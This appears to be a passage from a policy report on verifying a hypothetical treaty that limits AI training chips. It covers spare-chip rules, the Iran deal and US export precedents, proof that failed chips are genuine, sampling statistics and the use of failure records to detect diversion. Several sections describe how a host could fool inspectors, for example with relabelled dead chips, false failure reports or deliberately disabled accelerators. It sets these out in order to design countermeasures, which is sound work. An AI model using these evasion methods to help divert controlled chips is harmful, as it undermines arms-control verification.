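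Standbys should count in full because they are installed, powered and connected, and the host can use them at any moment. SemiAnalysis notes that some customers run less urgent jobs on such machines and interrupt them when a server fails. Two per cent of a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips has about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s. On the assumptions in the draft treaty's commentary, that could complete a banned training run in less than three days.

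The case for counting spares is weaker, because a sealed spare does no computing. But a technician can install a tray in about an hour, so a host that wanted more capacity could buy chips and call them spares. Counting everything would close that loophole and be simple to check. With a 14-day wait and whole-tray replacement, the spare stock would take up only 0.12% to 1.6% of a 100,000-chip limit.

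Counting spares toward the limit could nevertheless lead hosts to keep too few, because a host at its limit would have to give up a working chip for every spare. Such a host would then demand rapid approval of deliveries. Failed chips awaiting certified destruction would also count, leaving less room for working chips and spares. In the high case, a year's delay in destroying them would use up 9% of the limit.

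A separate ceiling for spares would avoid this. The site could be allowed a fixed number of installed chips, including standbys, plus a stock of spares based on its failure rate and waiting time. A tray could leave the store only when another came out of a rack. This one-for-one rule would keep the number of installed chips constant, but the removed trays would still contain healthy chips. In the high case, with 14-day repairs, about 345 trays would be away from their racks with more than 1,000 healthy chips in them, and the inspectorate would have to guard these as carefully as the spares.

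### The Iran deal's stored centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers used a separate stock of this kind. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, which also break down. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Iran agreed to cut the number of its basic centrifuges, called IR-1s, from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, of which 5,060 would keep operating. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a think tank in Washington, puts the number removed at more than 13,000. Iran didn't have to destroy these and stored them under continuous IAEA monitoring.

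The rules are in EEAS's *Annex I*, the text published by the European Union's diplomatic service. They cover most of what a chip agreement would need:

- Iran could operate no more than 5,060 IR-1s at its main plant in Natanz for ten years.
- It could use stored IR-1s only to replace failed or damaged machines of the same type, one for one.
- The IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed or suffered damage before Iran removed it.
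- If the stock fell to 500 or below, Iran could make new IR-1s at up to the average monthly rate of failure, but could not let the stock exceed 500.
- For 15 years, the IAEA could continuously monitor the stored machines to check that they stayed in storage or replaced failed ones.

The spare machines were stored in a hall of the Natanz plant, so replacements were close at hand. They did not count towards the limit of 5,060, though there were more than twice that number in storage. The negotiators evidently trusted the monitoring enough to allow a large reserve beside the working machines.

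Iran used the rule regularly. The IAEA (2018) reported in February that Iran had taken 20 centrifuges out of storage as replacements, and in August that it had taken 34. Early the following year, the IAEA (2019) reported none. The number installed stayed within the limit throughout. If each figure covers one quarter, the first two correspond to annual replacement rates of 1.6% and 2.7%, well within the range for AI chips. Iran probably never needed the provision for new production, because at 34 replacements a quarter the initial stock would have lasted for decades.

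The refill rule is a good model for a chip agreement. It ties new supply to the observed failure rate and sets a ceiling, so a host can't build up its stock simply by using fewer spares than expected. But the agreement should not copy the figure of 500, which was about 10% of the operating machines. The same share of a 100,000-chip cluster would be 10,000 spares, far more than a 14-day wait requires.

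Centrifuges were also easier to supervise in some ways. The IAEA had plenty of time to confirm each failure because only a few dozen centrifuges were replaced each quarter. The chip site would have about 110 replacements a quarter in the low case and 2,250 in the high case. With standby chips, the site could tolerate a short wait for confirmation, but how to confirm that a chip has really failed is a separate problem.

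Later events showed how much the arrangement depended on continuous monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped allowing many of the inspections. The IAEA (2024) reported that it could no longer check that stored centrifuges had either remained in storage or replaced failed ones. In June 2022, Iran had the agency's monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

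Spare chips would be somewhat easier to recount after such a gap, because inspectors could install them and verify their identities through attestation. But inspectors would still have to find out where any missing chips had gone and what they had been used for in the meantime.

### The American rule on replacement parts

US export law already applies a one-for-one rule to AI chips. The rule is part of a licence exception, which lets a company export something without applying for an individual licence if it meets certain conditions. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the conditions as of August 2026 in *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*.

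An exporter may send a part without a licence only for the immediate repair of equipment that reached its owner lawfully. Each new part must replace an old one and may not improve the equipment's performance. The owner must destroy the old part or promptly return it to the supplier. This exception does not apply if the original licence required a new licence for replacements.

Exporters may not use the exception to send parts "to be held abroad as spares for future use". But if the original authorisation included spares, the exporter may replace those the owner uses. A foreign data centre would therefore have to settle the size of its stock when it first buys the cluster. If it planned for 30 spares and turned out to need 400, it would have to apply for a licence or find another legal basis for the rest.

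It is uncertain whether a whole tray qualifies as a replacement part. The definition includes subassemblies, such as a circuit board with its components, but excludes major subsystems made up of several subassemblies. A single accelerator module seems to fit, but a GB200 tray might not, because it contains two processor boards and other equipment. The exception also covers replacing complete defective equipment, but not equipment "worn out from normal use". That distinction would be hard to apply to a chip that has gradually used up its spare memory rows.

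eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* determines whether the exception covers advanced chips. In the version of July 2026, most licence exceptions are closed to these chips if they are going to China or certain other countries, or to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. RPL is one of the few that remain open. The Federal Register (2024) explains that an amendment in April of that year made clear that only the listed exceptions may be used. So, on the July text, an American supplier could replace a failed accelerator in a lawfully supplied Chinese cluster without a new licence. Both provisions predate the BIS rule of 19 November 2026, which changed other parts of the chip controls, so a supplier would have to check that they still stand.

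RPL has the right basic exchange for a treaty, but its verification is weak. The exporter decides whether the conditions are met, and no inspector confirms the failure first, whereas the IAEA did so in Iran. The old part can leave after the new one arrives, and the only deadline is "promptly". The exception requires special records, including a certificate that the old part was destroyed or returned, only for certain security scanners and military items, which do not include AI chips.

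### Where to keep the stock

Spares could be kept in a sealed store at the data centre, in a depot run by the inspectorate or in the manufacturer's warehouse. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| | Sealed store on site | Inspectorate's depot | Manufacturer's warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the rack | About an hour | Hours to a few days | Days to weeks |
| Main security risk | Secret removal by the host | Theft in transit; tampering at the depot | Theft on a longer journey; tampering before delivery |
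| Host's risk of being cut off | Low | Moderate | High if a rival state controls exports |

A host could wait several days for a replacement tray without much harm, because the standbys keep the run going. The main effect of keeping spares far away is that more trays are out of use at any time.

The main security risk of an on-site store is that the host might secretly remove parts from it. Even the low-case stock of 30 trays is more than twice the 13 that a banned three-month run would need, and inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and frequent counts to protect it. The store would matter less if the host openly broke the agreement and expelled the inspectors, because the host would already have 100,000 installed chips and a 14-day stock would add at most 1.6%.

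A depot would keep the trays out of the host's hands until the host needed them. It could also serve several sites with a smaller total stock, because failures at different sites would rarely peak together. In the low case, ten 100,000-chip sites would need about 300 spares in total with separate stores, but about 210 with a shared one. In the high case, sharing would reduce the total from about 4,000 to 3,600. However, the host would want to check a random sample of the trays for tampering, as it would with the inspectorate's seals.

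The fear of being cut off is reasonable. American rules allow the government to suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, stop a shipment at any stage and order the return of goods in transit. Moving the data centre to another country might not help. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that the licence requirement for advanced chips is based on where a company is headquartered, even when it operates elsewhere. A Chinese company that relied on an American manufacturer's warehouse could lose access to repairs in a political dispute, even if it had kept to the treaty.

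A host with that worry will want a large stock on site, but this looks to the other parties like preparation for breaking the agreement. One compromise would be to split the stock between the site and a depot. If the depot could deliver within three days, the site would need only about 10 trays in the low case and 100 in the high case. The depot could be in a third country that neither side controls.

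The host should also be physically able to open its own store, on camera, if the inspectorate misses the deadline for answering a repair request. The inspectorate could then delay a delivery from the depot but could not immediately stop repairs.

The Iran deal addressed the fear of a supply cut-off in two ways. Iran could make its own replacement centrifuges once the stock ran low, though few hosts could do the same with advanced chips. Iran's research reactor in Tehran needed uranium enriched to a higher level than the deal allowed Iran to produce, so the other parties promised to provide the uranium if no commercial supplier would. They would deliver about 5 kilograms at a time, each batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had turned the previous one into fuel or into targets for making isotopes. A chip agreement could guarantee spare trays on similar terms, with a new delivery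 due as soon as inspectors had confirmed that the previous one was in the racks.

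## Proving that a failed chip is genuine and out of use

A working accelerator can prove its identity by attestation. The inspectorate sends it a fresh message, and the chip signs the message with a key stored inside it. A dead chip often cannot do this, so inspectors can confirm only that it looks like the one on the register.

Inspectors need to establish both the identity and the condition of a chip that the host presents as failed. The host may have kept the registered chip and handed over another, perhaps one that failed years ago or a replica with a copied label. The chip may also be healthy or repairable even though the host declared it dead. Attestation cannot settle both questions, because a reply proves the chip's identity but also shows that at least part of it still works. If the chip doesn't reply, it may well be dead, but inspectors need other evidence of which chip it is.

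A host can also fake this lack of response, since a few bent pins in a power connector are enough to stop an accelerator whose silicon is intact. A chip that has genuinely failed, meanwhile, may still respond. Of the six chips that the staff of the Delta supercomputer replaced, four would not start up, but the other two had memory errors and could perhaps still have attested.

### The trade in repairing banned chips

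The best evidence that broken accelerators remain valuable comes from China, where Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace chips restricted by US export controls, so independent shops repair them. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small companies that repair H100s, A100s and other chips. One company repaired up to 500 chips a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers, set up like a customer's data centre. Another could repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of the original selling price.

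Together, these two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year, almost as many as a site with 100,000 chips would replace in the high case. The first company's fee is less than a tenth of the roughly $31,000 that a new H100 cost in 2025. A cheat could therefore repair a useful number of "dead" chips quite cheaply.

The companies themselves supplied these figures anonymously, and the figures don't include a success rate. Some of the work is as simple as repairing a fan, but the companies also diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and memory, which are typical reasons for a data centre to stop using a chip.

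Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If that were true of every chip, 20 to 50% would need repair each year, far more than the 9% in the high case. The sources may have a skewed view because repairers mostly see chips that have failed, and some of the chips in China had been running around the clock for years without the manufacturer's support.

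A ruined board does not prove that the processor on it is unusable. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found that some repair shops salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and use them to build versions by hand with more memory than Nvidia's own. One person the journalists met in China thought it was not especially hard to unsolder a GPU and give it new solder contacts. Adding memory is easier on graphics cards, where the memory chips sit separately on the board, than on an accelerator with high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor.

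Demand for these services is likely to last. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Without repairs, the median stock would lose 3,000 to 59,000 H100-equivalents a year at the replacement rates in the low and high cases. A failed chip taken undetected from a monitored site would be easy to sell, which is a good reason for the draft treaty's rule that broken chips count as functional.

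### The Super Micro case

A criminal case in New York shows how someone might deceive inspectors with hardware that doesn't work. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly put thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas, where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones.

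Some of these replicas stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used some of them again for an inspection by the Department of Commerce. Before the inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

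The alleged deception also involved people and documents. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

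Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court. The charges against both remain unproven. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, though the only source for this is Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

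An inspector would have exposed one of the replicas by trying to switch it on, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* advises inspectors to check that equipment is operational. That check doesn't help with failed chips, because nobody expects them to run. Replicas would therefore be easier to hide in a store of broken trays than in a warehouse of supposedly new servers. Genuine dead chips with false labels would be even harder to detect, and a host could collect these from its own earlier failures or buy them.

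### Five checks on a failed part

The table compares five checks by what they reveal about a chip's identity and its condition.

| Check | Evidence of identity | Evidence that the chip is out of use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken custody from the rack | Strong, if the chip attested in the rack | None | A single gap breaks the chain |
| Serial number | Weak | None | Anyone can move or copy a label |
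| Last attestation before removal | Strong at the moment of the reply | None, since a reply shows that the chip partly works | Many failed chips cannot reply |
| X-ray comparison | Moderate, or strong with an earlier image of the same chip | Little | Working and failed silicon can look the same |
| Laboratory teardown | Strong | Usually strong | Destroys the chip and takes too long to use on all of them |

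If a chip cannot attest, the best evidence of its identity is its chain of custody. Suppose the chips in a rack attest every hour, and one that replied at 13:00 does not reply at 14:00. If the seal on its tray is still intact, the chip must be the one that replied at 13:00. A camera then follows the tray from the rack to a container, and the inspectorate records the number of the container's seal. From then on, proof of the chip's identity depends on that seal. If the camera loses sight of the tray before the container is closed, inspectors can no longer be sure which chip they have, unless somebody repairs it and it attests again.

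Serial numbers take seconds to read and will catch honest mistakes, such as a tray in the wrong crate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a cheater could transfer a chip's identifier to a different chip or submit a replica bearing the correct identifier. It suggests using serial numbers for screening and attestation by a powered chip for confirmation. A dead chip cannot perform attestation, so it needs another method of confirmation.

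A last attestation just before the technician removes the tray is still useful, because on a four-chip tray it will normally confirm the three healthy chips and sometimes the faulty one. The inspectorate should send a new random number each time so that the host cannot replay an old reply.

If a chip doesn't respond in its rack, that proves little, because the host controls the power, cooling and network there. The inspectorate could retest the chip on its own bench, with a power supply and connections it trusts. If the chip starts, it can attest, and the host has to explain why it wants to write the chip off. If the chip doesn't start, the host may still have disabled it deliberately. For example, the host could remove a small component from the board of a healthy accelerator, let the accelerator fail the bench test, and put the component back months later.

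An X-ray shows whether a package contains a processor and the right number of memory stacks, so it should expose a hollow replica. Inspectors need an earlier image of a chip to tell it from other genuine chips of the same model. The irregular pattern of small bubbles in its solder joints could in principle serve as a fingerprint. Fresh solder would also suggest that somebody had taken the chip off its board. Recording these patterns for 100,000 chips would take a lot of work, but inspectors could do it for spares, which they have to check on arrival anyway.

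A teardown is the only one of the five checks that can establish both a chip's identity and its condition. A laboratory opens the package, examines the silicon and looks for the fault the host reported. It may miss an intermittent fault, so a chip with no visible damage warrants further questions but doesn't prove cheating.

The manufacturer may object that a teardown reveals its design. This objection is weak for a model on general sale, because a rival can buy one and open it, but stronger for chips that a company makes mainly for its own data centres. Teardowns of those chips could take place in the manufacturer's laboratory, with inspectors watching and recording only a few agreed features.

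### How many chips to take apart

A laboratory can examine only a sample of the failed chips. The chance that the sample includes at least one substitute is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used for checking replacement trays, where *p* is the fraction of substitutes among the failed chips and *n* is the number examined.

Suppose hosts hand over 3,000 failed chips in a year and 1% of them, or 30, are substitutes. The chance that 299 randomly chosen chips are all genuine is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so examining 299 chips gives a 95% chance of finding a substitute, if every examination succeeds. The laboratory would have to take apart slightly more than one chip per working day.

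The formula gives a slightly low figure because it allows the laboratory to pick the same chip twice. An exact calculation for 3,000 chips gives about 96%, and about 285 examinations would be enough for 95%.

Imperfect examinations matter more. If the laboratory recognises a substitute only with probability *d*, the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If *d* is one half, 299 examinations give a 78% chance.

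The next table uses these formulas to show how the required sample size changes. In the third row, 1,000 of the 3,000 chips can still attest on the inspectorate's bench, the same proportion as on Delta, and the laboratory can exclude them and sample from the other 2,000. The last row assumes that a host keeps 52 working GB200 accelerators, or 13 trays' worth, which is enough for a banned three-month run.

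| Substitutes among 3,000 failed chips | Examinations for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 30, and every examination succeeds | 299 |
| 30, and half of the examinations of substitutes fail | 598 |
| 30, all among the 2,000 chips that cannot attest | 199 |
| 52, and every examination succeeds | 172 |

Spreading the substitution over several years doesn't help the host much. If it kept 13 chips a year for four years, a laboratory examining 299 chips a year would have a 73% chance of catching it in any one year and more than a 99% chance over all four. Very small substitutions are much harder to detect. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three substitutes, the laboratory would have to take apart about 1,900 of the 3,000 chips.

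All this assumes that the host cannot influence which chips are sampled. The inspectorate should choose the sample only after the chips are under its seal. Otherwise the host could swap the genuine chips back in once it learned which ones were going to the laboratory. Both sides could contribute to the random number that selects the sample.

### Destruction, return or storage

After these checks, inspectors can watch the host destroy the failed chip, the host can return it to the manufacturer, or it can stay in a sealed store until it is obsolete.

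| | Witnessed destruction on site | Return to the manufacturer | Sealed storage until obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The manufacturer has to accept a certificate in place of the chip | Works as usual | The manufacturer has to accept a storage record |
| Failure analysis | Only on chips set aside beforehand | Possible on every chip | Possible later |
| Salvage of parts | Only parts removed beforehand | Healthy chips and boards can go back into use | None while the seal is on |
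| Residual data | The host destroys the drives too | The host has to remove the drives first | Drives can stay on site |
| Design secrets | Little exposure | Stay with the manufacturer | Little exposure while the seal is on |
| Main opportunity to cheat | Substitution beforehand, with no evidence left | Diversion on the journey or at the repair centre | A swap in the store, or reuse if the agreement collapses |

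#### Witnessed destruction

The silicon itself has to be destroyed, because crushing a board may leave the processor's package intact, and repair shops already salvage silicon from dead boards. Grinding the package into small fragments would be safer. Inspectors would check each chip's seal and serial number immediately before it goes into the grinder.

The work could take place on site or at a central plant. The hypothetical treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* allows the most capable chips in only a few places, including elimination facilities. Chips would have to travel to such a facility under seal, but one team of inspectors could serve many sites. Under the 1987 missile treaty, each side destroyed missiles at declared sites while the other's inspectors watched. The paper found no known major failure of that treaty's verification system. But missiles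 are much harder to counterfeit than chips, so the precedent gives more support for destroying chips under observation than for checking that they are genuine.

The host would worry mainly about losing warranty coverage. Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, and the company usually replaces a defective GPU, according to BNN Bloomberg. At 120 failures a month and $31,000 a chip, replacements would be worth about $45 million a year. Few hosts would give that up, so the manufacturer would need to accept the inspectorate's certificate of destruction in place of the chip. The American rule on replacement parts already allows destruction instead of return.

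Destroying a failed chip can also waste healthy ones, such as the second accelerator on a GB200 board. To save that accelerator, a technician would have to unsolder the failed one under supervision.

Once a chip is in fragments, nobody can check whether it was the right one. Failed chips should therefore stay in a sealed store until the laboratory has taken its sample and the inspectorate has reviewed the video of their removal.

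#### Return to the manufacturer

This is the normal commercial practice and suits the host best. The manufacturer can honour the warranty, put healthy chips back into use and keep its designs confidential. It can also study the fault, which helps the agreement too, because a defect across a production batch would explain a sudden rise in failures that might otherwise look suspicious.

The host's data should be fairly easy to protect. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so most of the risk comes from the tray's solid-state drives and the small memories that hold its settings. A technician can remove the drives in front of inspectors and destroy them on site. The inspectorate should stop accepting a dead chip's attestation key once the chip is in storage, because anyone who extracted the key could use it to make another device impersonate that chip.

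The larger difficulty is trust in the manufacturer. If a Chinese host sends failed Ascend chips to Huawei, other governments may suspect that the two are working together. If it sends Nvidia chips to an American repair centre, the host may fear that a returned tray contains something extra. The Super Micro indictment is a further reason for caution, because the defendants allegedly included a co-founder of the manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, these two allegedly tried to have holds lifted that the company's compliance team had placed on shipments.

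Inspectors should therefore check for themselves that returned chips have arrived. Shipments should also stay under one seal from the site to the repair centre, because the alleged scheme relied on an intermediary that could repack servers on the way.

#### Sealed storage

Storing a failed chip preserves the evidence, so the inspectorate can still examine the chip with a new method if one becomes available in three years. The host also keeps its data and avoids the cost of a grinder.

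It is difficult to decide when a chip is obsolete. In June 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China and were selling for up to $82,000. Buyers had turned to older hardware after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. An agreement that made new chips scarcer might have the same effect. By Nvidia's published speeds, about 51 A100s exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, so a store of failed A100s could remain sensitive for many years.

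The store would also keep growing. At 120 failures a month, it would hold 7,200 failed chips after five years, even if the host had returned all the healthy ones to use. Inspectors would have to guard crates that nobody had any reason to open, like the boxed replicas in the Super Micro case. If the agreement then collapsed, the host could repair the failed chips. One shop working at the pace of the larger company in the Reuters report would need 14 months to get through them all, and many would probably be beyond repair.

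#### A sequence that uses all three

Storing most dead chips briefly and then destroying them looks safest. They could stay under seal for about three months while the laboratory draws its sample, and then go to an elimination facility. The manufacturer would give warranty credit based on the certificates.

The manufacturer could also take part in the laboratory work. Its engineers need some of the failed chips to find out what went wrong, and the inspectorate needs to open a random sample anyway, so one examination could serve both purposes if inspectors are present. Only trays and boards with healthy chips would then need to be returned to the manufacturer, and those chips can attest before they leave and again when they arrive.

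### Random return requests

Inspectors can also ask for a chip that the host has not offered. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes random requests of this kind for American export controls. Owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips by an established carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would compare the identifiers with the export records and return the chips. A missing, late or altered chip would lead to an investigation or an on-site audit.

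The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the right country. The proposal rates the method as highly effective, although no export authority uses it yet. It suggests starting with a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

For the data centre, a return request is much like a repair. A technician replaces the chip and updates the register. The authority could lend chips from a reserve stock so that the owner loses no capacity. In a GB200 rack, however, a request for one chip would mean sending a tray of four, and the receiving office would need equipment to power it. Without a power-on test, staff would have to rely on serial numbers and their own ability to recognise a replica. The proposal calls for training them to spot swapped labels and copies.

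It makes more sense for the inspectorate to request trays that are in storerooms than chips picked from the whole register, especially since installed chips can attest over the network. If 52 of 100,000 chips were missing, the inspectorate would need about 5,800 requests for a 95% chance of naming one of them. The example site in the account of the chip register had 307 trays in storerooms, and if 13 were missing, about 70 requests would give the same chance.

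Inspectors already on site could look in the storeroom. Return requests are more useful where the inspectorate has no permanent staff, for instance at a small data centre or the manufacturer's repair centre. The repair centre would have to produce a particular failed chip at short notice, which would be difficult if it had passed the chip on to someone else.

A host that has diverted a chip can answer a return request by claiming that the chip has failed. It might then send a different dead chip with the diverted chip's label, which takes minutes to move. The inspectorate should therefore accept only failures that were registered before the request, and even then it should demand the chip and compare it with the fault log and any earlier X-ray. If the host reports a failure after the request arrives, the inspectorate should treat the chip as missing until a laboratory has examined it.

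## What failure records can and cannot reveal about diversion

Examining failed chips one by one is slow, so an inspectorate might instead compare the total failures a site reports with the number expected. This would work fairly well if the true failure rate were known, because every false report adds to the total and a host that makes enough of them should stand out. At present nobody knows the rate, and the uncertainty is large enough that a host could hide the diversion of thousands of chips a year.

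### Testing against a known failure rate

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and everyone agrees that 2% of them fail each year, so the expected total is 2,000 failures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about √2,000, or 45. An honest site would have more than 2,134 failures, three standard deviations above the expected total, about once in 700 years. The inspectorate could therefore set an alarm at that level and rarely get a false alarm.

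A host that reported 208 false failures would have a 95% chance of setting off this alarm. However, 52 GB200 accelerators are enough for a banned three-month training run, and a host that reported only 52 false failures would set it off about 3% of the time. Even if the failure rate were known perfectly, the annual total would not reliably reveal a diversion large enough to break the draft treaty's limit.

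Monthly totals are better at revealing a sudden theft. The site should report about 167 failures a month, and an excess of 39 would trigger an alarm. If the host reported all 52 false failures in one month, the chance of an alarm would be about 85%, compared with about 5% if it spread them evenly over the year.

Failures are also less independent than this calculation assumes. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of Titan, an American supercomputer with one GPU in each server. How long a GPU lasted depended on its cabinet's location and its position inside the cabinet. When neighbouring chips tend to fail together, totals vary more from year to year. If chips always failed in groups of five, which is an extreme case, the standard deviation would be 100 instead of 45, and only an excess of 300 or more would stand out.

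### When nobody knows the true rate

For a site of this size, the low case is 450 replacements a year and the high case is about 9,000. If the low case were true, a host could report about 8,500 false failures a year and stay within the published range.

That is about half the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3 (16,384 H100s). If they were GB200s, they would have the computing power of about 21,000 H100s, more than Meta's cluster. Salpekar and colleagues put later training clusters at 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, but the draft treaty's threshold for a covered cluster is only 16 H100s, and 21,000 is more than 1,300 times that. Under the assumptions in the treaty's commentary, the GB200s could complete a banned training run in about 13 hours. At 23 false failures a day, the host would have its 52 accelerators in just over two days, so it could start long before the year was over. It could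 also divide the chips among several small sites, which would be harder to find than one large site.

More data would not solve this problem by itself, because the host supplies the data. At a true rate of 2% a year, a site of 100,000 chips has 400 failures in about ten weeks, enough to estimate its rate to within about 10%. But if the host exaggerates failures from the first day, the false ones become part of the baseline and no later change reveals them. Exaggeration is particularly hard to detect in a new cluster, where genuine failures are also common.

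Inspectors could use other sites as the baseline, but rates also vary among honest sites. The table shows how much this variation matters, assuming an average rate of 2% and treating it as a second source of randomness. The first column gives the standard deviation of the honest sites' true rates as a share of the average.

| Variation between honest sites | Extra failures needed to stand out | Equivalent in H100s, if the chips are GB200s | Multiple of the covered-cluster threshold |
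|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 340 | 21 |
| 10% | 615 | 1,500 | 96 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 3,000 | 190 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 7,500 | 470 |

No published study measures this variation across large training clusters, but there is certainly some, because operators have different policies on when to replace a suspect chip. Even if the variation were only 10%, a host could hide several hundred chips a year.

### Why custody comes first

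A false failure report helps a cheating host only if the host can then divert the chip. Suppose the inspectorate keeps every failed chip under seal from the time it leaves the rack until it is destroyed. A host that reports 8,500 working chips as failed has to hand them all over, and the replacements only restore its cluster to its previous size. At $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, the host also loses about $260 million of hardware, or passes the cost to a manufacturer that will want to know why the returned chips work.

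If custody holds, the inspectorate can prevent diversion without knowing the true failure rate. Failure records then serve as a backup in case custody has an unnoticed weakness.

This argument depends on the sealed chip being the one that came out of the rack. If the host can substitute an old dead chip, it gains a working accelerator with each false report. The laboratory's random sample is meant to catch such substitutions, but it would be less likely to do so if there were many false reports. Suppose the laboratory takes apart 299 chips a year and the host substitutes 13. Among 450 failed chips, the laboratory would almost certainly find at least one of the 13. Among 9,000, its chance would be 35%, and it would need to examine about 1,850 chips to raise that to 95%. The sample therefore has to grow with the number of reported failures, and the agreement could require the host to pay for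 the extra examinations.

Custody must also have almost no gaps. To obtain 52 chips, a host would need a lapse, such as a blocked camera or an unscanned tray, in 12% of removals if there were 450 a year, but in only 0.6% if there were 9,000. The host could get more attempts by exaggerating the failure rate.

Finally, the argument assumes that a high failure rate brings the host no other privileges, but under some rules it would. With a 14-day wait for new parts, the high case would justify about 400 spare trays, compared with 30 in the low case. The host would also have healthy chips it had reported as failed in the sealed store, about 2,100 if chips stay there for three months before destruction. If it broke the agreement openly, it could use both stocks, but this advantage would be modest because together they would add less than 4% to a cluster of 100,000 chips. A rule that let hosts replace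 failed chips with faster ones would create a bigger incentive to overreport failures, unless the agreement limited computing capacity as well as the number of chips.

Inspectors should also ask questions when a site reports unusually few failures. The hardware may be reliable, but the host could also be making unreported repairs with undeclared spares.

### Honest reasons for a high failure rate

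A rise in failures usually has an innocent explanation, and the main ones leave different patterns.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad production batch | Chips with the same production codes fail, at several sites | The manufacturer's batch records |
| Firmware or driver fault | Failures rise suddenly after an update, and many chips work again after a fix | Version history and tests on the inspectorate's bench |
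| Cooling or power failure | Neighbouring chips fail at about the same time | Rack positions, temperature and power records |
| Ageing | Failures rise gradually, mostly among older chips | Installation dates in the register |
| Heavier use | Failures rise with operating hours and load | The site's electricity consumption |

A bad batch of chips can easily set off the alarm. If 10% of a delivery of 5,000 chips failed, the site would have 500 extra failures, nearly four times the margin of 134. A site would find it fairly hard to blame a bad batch falsely, because other customers usually have chips from the same batch and theirs should be failing too.

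Firmware can change the failure pattern from one year to the next. Faults in PCIe devices were negligible in an earlier version of Meta's training system but accounted for 18% of interruptions in the version that Salpekar and colleagues describe. The increase came partly from the faulty drive firmware and partly from GPUs that reported memory and data errors. An inspectorate that relied on the previous year's figures would have found the increase suspicious.

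Heat is a plausible reason for the pattern on Titan. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), earlier work linked the reliability of Titan's GPUs to how well they shed heat, and a cabinet's location is a rough guide to the temperature around it. Of the 19,319 GPUs in the data, 3,093 first failed with a double-bit memory error and 1,127 by losing their connection to the server, together 22%. Failures can also have causes outside the building. Cui and colleagues list eight outages of the whole Delta supercomputer, one of them after a tornado made the power supply fluctuate.

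A host could stage a cooling failure more easily than a bad batch of chips, because all the evidence of a cooling failure is on the host's own site. Inspectors would want to see damaged pumps or pipes as well as temperature records.

Ageing makes any fixed failure rate unreliable. *SuperBench* (2024), which describes a system for testing cloud servers before they fail, rejects a constant rate because GPU servers degrade gradually. It estimates each server's risk from its history, including how many incidents it has had and how long ago the last one was. An inspectorate could fit a similar model to data from many sites.

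The failure rate to expect also depends on how heavily a site uses its chips. Delta's H100s averaged 20% utilisation while staff were still bringing them into service, and some ran no jobs at all. The failure rate per chip from that period would be a poor guide to the rate in a cluster that trains models around the clock.

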